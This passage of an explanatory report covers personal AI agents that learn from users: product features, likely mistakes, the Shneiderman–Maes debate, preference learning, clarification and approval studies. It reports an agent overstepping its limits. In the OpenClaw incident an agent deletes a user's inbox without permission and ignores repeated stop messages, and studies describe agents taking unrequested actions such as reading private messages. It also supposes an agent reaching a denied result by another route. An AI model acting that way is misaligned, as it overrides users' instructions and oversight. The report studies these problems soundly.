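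Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, relies heavily on what people tell it. Users give it goals, such as selling a car, and it can work towards these after the app is closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that it also remembers details a person has mentioned only once and makes suggestions without being asked. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys anything, but according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, it can do "low-risk" tasks without approval.

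| Assistant | What it takes from existing records | What users tell it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC (2025 version) | Appointments, tasks and some facts about the user | Preferences and things to remember | Send briefings and draft emails unasked; add calendar events on request |
| Gemini with Personal Intelligence | Interests, relationships and specific details such as a booking | Questions and corrections | Tailor its answers and carry out requests |
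| Muse | Saved posts and data from connected services | Goals, preferences and personal details | Make suggestions and do low-risk tasks unasked; send emails and buy things with approval |

These makers' pages are announcements, with no figures on how often the assistant is right, how many of its suggestions people accept or how much time it saves. Their examples show what an assistant can do when it works well. The trials of Gumbo and Coco, which watch the whole screen, measured what users thought of the help, but had only five and ten participants.

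### Google's list of likely mistakes

Google has been more forthcoming about how Personal Intelligence can go wrong. Woodward warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photographs of someone at a golf course and assume that the person loves golf, when the person is there only out of love for a son. Woodward gives this as an illustration and doesn't report that it happened to anyone. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, lists more examples, and the causes differ:

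| Possible mistake | Cause |
|---|---|
| Assuming that someone loves golf | The photographs don't show why the person was there |
| Recommending the sequel to a book the user returned | Gemini has the purchase but misses the return |
| Suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Gemini has missed the end of the relationship |
| Suggesting heavy metal concerts | The tickets in the user's email were a present for a brother |
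| Treating a future application deadline as past | Gemini has confused the dates |
| Suggesting a steakhouse a week after the user said "I don't usually eat steak" | Gemini has overlooked a correction |

As with the bank's card offers, another hundred pictures from the same golf course would not settle the question, but a picture of the parent playing alone might help. For the book and the anniversary, a record of the return or the divorce could correct the mistake. The agent would need a way to distinguish the user's preferences from other people's to handle the concert tickets, which the shared-memory agents in Hu and colleagues' tests also had difficulty doing.

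In the last two mistakes, Gemini has the deadline and the statement about steak but fails to use them properly, so the problem is not in learning from behaviour. The same problem can affect Woodward's remedy for the golf example, which is for the user to tell Gemini "I don't like golf". Google says such a correction will sometimes fail. It does not say how often any of these mistakes happen.

### The OpenClaw inbox

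The best-known failure of a personal agent in early 2026 also had little to do with learning from observation. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted her entire inbox and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete her emails, so it is unclear how many she lost.

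Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, the same procedure had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, an agent shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more, and in doing so it lost her instruction to wait.

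This explains why the agent no longer had an order to wait, but not why it started deleting mail. Someone suggested that it had other instructions to be proactive. Yue replied, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed one. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent it several messages telling it to stop. None of these accounts describes the agent deleting mail because it had learned that Yue usually did so.

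A better model of Yue's habits might have led the agent to delete the right messages, but it would not have restored her instruction, and she had not given the agent permission to delete any. Her limit was a sentence in the text the agent was working from, so its reliability depended on how the agent handled that text. The MIT agents kept the user's do-it threshold as a setting in the program, where a long inbox could not erase it.

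### Why most agents stop at a suggestion

Everyday use has confirmed one important laboratory result, that learning from the individual user improves prediction. Personal models made Priority Inbox more accurate than a shared model alone, just as LongNAP predicted better when it trained on its own user. But the laboratory tests did little to predict the worst failures. Friday's early tests were promising until users failed to answer it in time, and OpenClaw worked for weeks on an inbox too small to trigger compaction. Most tests of prediction leave out slow replies, other people's time and very long sessions, because none of these affects whether a program can guess a user's next action.

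The accuracy agents have achieved is also much more useful for ranking items than for acting on them. By Horvitz's rule, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time should act only if a mistake does less than four times as much harm as a correct action does good. Moving a message up or down a list easily meets that condition, but deleting it often doesn't.

Drafting is also attractive because most of the work in an email is writing it. Suppose an agent's draft saves the user three minutes, and she needs 20 seconds to check and send it. Sending it without asking would save her only those 20 seconds more. If a wrong email takes half an hour to put right, *B* is 20 seconds and *C* is 1,800, so the agent should send the email itself only if it is more than about 99 per cent sure that she would approve it. When it is less sure, a draft gives her most of the benefit with very little of the risk.

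The same calculation favours acting without asking when checking takes nearly as long as doing the task, as with filing a newsletter. Muse's exemption for low-risk tasks therefore makes sense, as long as Muse doesn't repeat a harmless step dozens of times, as Friday did.

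## How can users correct and control an agent that learns from them?

In 1997, Pattie Maes twice publicly debated Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, the critic whose doubts had influenced her group's designs. They disagreed over whether people should hand work to software that learns about them or get better tools for doing the work themselves. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) includes excerpts from the debates.

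### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people can point at visible objects, see the result at once and easily undo it. One of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and the time taken to decide on their treatment. Some odd lines in the plot came from drug raids, in which police had brought in a group of people on one day for the same offence. A person could spot the lines at a glance, but Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

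His main concern was responsibility. People who can predict what a program will do can answer for the results. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he added that even occasional surprises discourage people, because they have to stop, work out what has changed and wonder what will change next. Asking them before each change helps, but it interrupts them. He preferred control panels and procedures that users record themselves and can stop and undo.

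Maes argued that direct manipulation suited a kind of computer that was disappearing. In the late 1970s, every file was where its user had put it. By 1997, computers were connected to a network that other people changed constantly, most new users had little training, and they had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people with too much work eventually have to delegate some of it, and said she wouldn't repair her car's engine herself even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

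Shneiderman and Maes narrowed their disagreement in their rebuttals. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and accepted that programs could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, if what the user sees stays predictable. Maes said that Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for untrained people using the web. She suggested adding an agent to his film browser to highlight films the user might like. She also said she had focused on tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page.

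Maes and Shneiderman agreed that users must understand an agent and be able to control it. In her written position for the second debate, in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage she called the two approaches complementary, and said users should be able to bypass an agent and should take responsibility for what it does.

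Maes didn't see why responsibility was a special problem for agents, more than for other software. This is the weakest part of her case. An ordinary program does much the same thing for everyone, so a manual or a colleague can warn a new user about it. A learning agent's behaviour depends on its record of one person and may change overnight. Users can hardly take responsibility for what it does unless they can find out what it has learned. Maes had recommended showing users the agent's model of them, but Shneiderman said he rarely saw this done.

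### What users want to know

Ten years later, *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) reported what test users of CALO, the assistant that included PTIME, said affected their trust in it. Their concerns included how the system worked, where its information came from and whether they could check its results. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants that Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes an explanation system for such assistants. It was meant to tell users why the assistant was doing something and to reassure them that the assistant's knowledge of the task reflected standard practice.

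A good explanation can also reduce trust, and sometimes should. If an agent explains that it archived a fraud warning because the user had archived six card offers from the same bank, she learns that it can't tell the two apart. But she still has to correct it, and the available methods repair different things:

| Method | What it can repair in the bank example | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
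| Explanation by past examples | Shows her that the agent relied on card offers | Changes nothing by itself |
| Readable rule | She narrows "archive this sender" to "archive this sender's promotions" | The agent may misjudge what counts as a promotion |
| Editable proposition | She deletes "not interested in her bank's messages", which other programs may also use | The agent may infer it again from the next six card offers |
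| Hypothetical example | She makes a dummy fraud warning and leaves it in the inbox, before a real one arrives | One example may not cover a notice about charges |
| "Don't do this again" | Stops a repeat of the mistake | "This" could mean fraud warnings, the bank or archiving in general |
| Edit to a draft | Corrects the agent's reply to the bank, and perhaps later ones | The agent has to guess why she made the change |
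| Direct question | Settles which rule she is following | The agent must first recognise that it is unsure |

Readable rules and propositions let a user correct many future decisions at once, but she has to go and look for them. She can make edits or tell the agent "don't do this again" as she works, when she can already see that something is wrong, but these corrections carry less information because each concerns a single case.

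### Learning from edits

Users regularly correct agents that write drafts, because people edit drafts before sending them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents CIPHER, a method that turns these edits into written descriptions of what the user likes.

When a new writing task arrives, CIPHER retrieves the preferences it recorded for up to five of the most similar earlier tasks. A language model merges these into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and writes a draft to match. The user then edits the draft. If she changes very little, CIPHER stores the description it used. If she changes more, the model compares the two versions and writes a preference that would explain the edits, which CIPHER stores instead. The language model itself doesn't change, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

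Gao and colleagues measured the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of words or parts of words that she would have to insert, delete or replace. Their user was GPT-4, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. These are the total distances over 200 tasks, using the best version of CIPHER for each column:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
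| One general preference, learned early and kept | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Program with the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails. Summaries were worse when the agent learned one preference for everything than when it learned nothing, so it matters that an agent records when a preference applies. In a small check with three people, 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries needed no edits, compared with 77 per cent from a program given the true preference. The three people followed a preference the researchers had assigned, so this doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn their own.

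Fewer edits did not always mean a better description. In the version whose emails needed the least editing, the description was closer to the correct hidden preference than to the other three only 36 per cent of the time. Other versions reached up to 49 per cent, but their emails needed more editing. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a user shouldn't trust a description just because the drafts have improved.

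CIPHER also assumes that every edit reflects a preference. Suppose a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" because a client has just phoned to move a meeting. An agent with no record of the call may conclude that she prefers Thursdays. If she is in a hurry and sends a draft unread, CIPHER counts the draft as a success.

### Assistance games

An agent that treats its description of the user as settled has no reason to check it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a setup that gives the agent a reason, which researchers now call an assistance game. The two players, a person and a robot, receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible goals and revises them as it watches her act.

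In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only observes. If it watched someone make coffee and simply adopted her goal, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for her to have coffee, and asking her a question is useful whenever the answer would help it serve her better.

The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, she values each paperclip at 0.49 and each staple at 0.51. She makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If she considered only the value of her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was doing this would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

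People who know that an agent is learning from them may teach it better by working differently than they normally would. This complicates learning by observation, because an agent that watches all day sees both deliberate lessons and ordinary work. A user who has forgotten that the agent is running isn't trying to teach it, and the agent may make mistakes if it treats her shortcuts as lessons.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make strong assumptions: the person knows her goal, it never changes, and she and the robot start with the same probabilities. Their best strategies also depend on coordinating perfectly beforehand, though the researchers acknowledge that real people won't follow a prearranged strategy. The robot must also assume how reliably she pursues her goal. In their simulations, it learned best when it assumed moderate reliability. If it assumes she acts randomly, it learns nothing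 from her actions, and if it assumes she acts perfectly, many goals fit the same actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a user has archived all her bank's card offers, and the bank now sends a notice about its charges. She may want nothing from the bank in her inbox, or she may only want to avoid advertising. The agent gives the first goal a probability of 90 per cent and the second 10 per cent. Archiving the notice saves her 10 seconds if she wants nothing from the bank. If she wanted to see it, she loses 60 seconds finding it later. Leaving it in the inbox counts as zero.

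If the agent archives the notice without asking, the expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3 seconds. If it asks and she answers correctly, it archives the notice only when she wants that, and the expected gain is 0.9 × 10, or 9 seconds. The answer is therefore worth 6 seconds. If the question takes her 15 seconds to read and answer, the agent shouldn't ask about this one notice. But if the answer also applies to the next eleven notices, it is worth 72 seconds, and the agent should ask.

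Two changes to the example reduce the value of asking:

- She answers carelessly and is right only 90 per cent of the time, whichever goal she has. The expected gain after asking falls to 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 60, or 7.5 seconds, so the answer is worth 4.5 seconds per notice.
- The agent shows her what it has archived, and she can reverse a mistake in 5 seconds. Archiving without asking now gains 8.5 seconds on average, so even a perfect answer is worth only half a second per notice.

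An agent that was certain of the user's goal would gain nothing from her answer, so it would never ask. Asking therefore protects her only while the agent is unsure, and an agent that becomes certain too early loses its reason to defer to her.

The calculation also assumes that her real goal is one of the two. If she is avoiding the bank because she is in debt, she may honestly answer that she wants nothing from it, and the agent will help her ignore the problem. Asking can distinguish between explanations the agent has already considered, even when observation can't, but it can't reveal one the agent hasn't considered.

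### Tests of agents that ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to language models. Its program, REVOIR, lists several things a user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve its next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once.

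In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of them when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a program that always asked.

A separate test on ambiguous questions let simulated users correct wrong answers. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. General reasoning models asked fewer questions when the researchers had them reason for longer, so a more capable model may not be better at checking what its user meant.

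REVOIR looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question can be useful because it leads to a better one. Knowing whether a trip is for work may not change which flight an agent picks, but it helps the agent decide whether to ask about the employer's travel rules.

Other recent results also favour fewer, better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about vague programming tasks. The model matched GPT-5's result of 36.8 per cent with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 64.9 per cent of the checkpoints in its tasks when its instructions described a user waiting to answer questions. When they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed, it reached 56 per cent, though each question improved its results more.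 The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and decided correctly whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases, including clear instructions. The second figure is more useful because an agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first.

The users in REVOIR's tests were language models, which don't get tired of questions as people do.

### Approving without reading

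An agent can also ask the user to approve a specific action. This is the usual safeguard in current products, but people often use it badly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

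One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method of control | Average requests for approval | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
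|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46% |
| User's own standing rules | 10.9 | 60% |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked them about. Writing the rules also took time, so the total saving was too small to be reliable. All three groups felt highly in control.

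The study probably overstates the danger in some ways, because nothing real was at stake and some approvals may have been sensible. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. It is harder to explain away the 12 who let it read private messages, or the 12 who let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Approval requests can also be hard to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind in everyday products, a single line showing the proposed command, gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests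 in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated permission requests, an automatic reviewer that users can hardly control. An agent could instead learn from past approvals, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue. An agent that mistook habit or fatigue for trust would ask less and less often because its user had stopped reading the requests.

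### Undoing mistakes afterwards

Asking users to approve each action is a poor safeguard for small tasks, because checking can take longer than doing the work. Suppose a user can file a message in 2 seconds and takes 3 seconds to read and approve a suggested filing. Approving 100 filings takes her 300 seconds, while doing them herself would take 200. If the agent files all 100 without asking and gets five wrong, and each mistake takes 20 seconds to fix, she spends 100 seconds on corrections. She can undo only the mistakes she notices, so she also needs to look through a list of what the agent did, which might take another 50 seconds. The total of 150 seconds is still less than filing the messages herself.

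An agent can't undo some actions, such as a payment that the seller refuses to return or an email that a colleague has read. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. An agent can move messages to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, or hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. Eager's backup copies served the same purpose in 1991. Delay doesn't help when an agent reads something private and passes it to a company's server, because the disclosure has already happened by the time the user finds out.

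Asking for approval is worth the interruption for these actions, and users will read requests more carefully if they get fewer of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that each request show whether the user could recover from the action.

A refusal can be as ambiguous as "don't do this again". People in the same study described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. The paper also raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can get the same result another way. Suppose a user refuses to let an agent open her bank statements, and it works out her spending from receipts in her email. The agent has respected her refusal if she only wanted to protect the statements, but not if she didn't want it to look at her spending at all.
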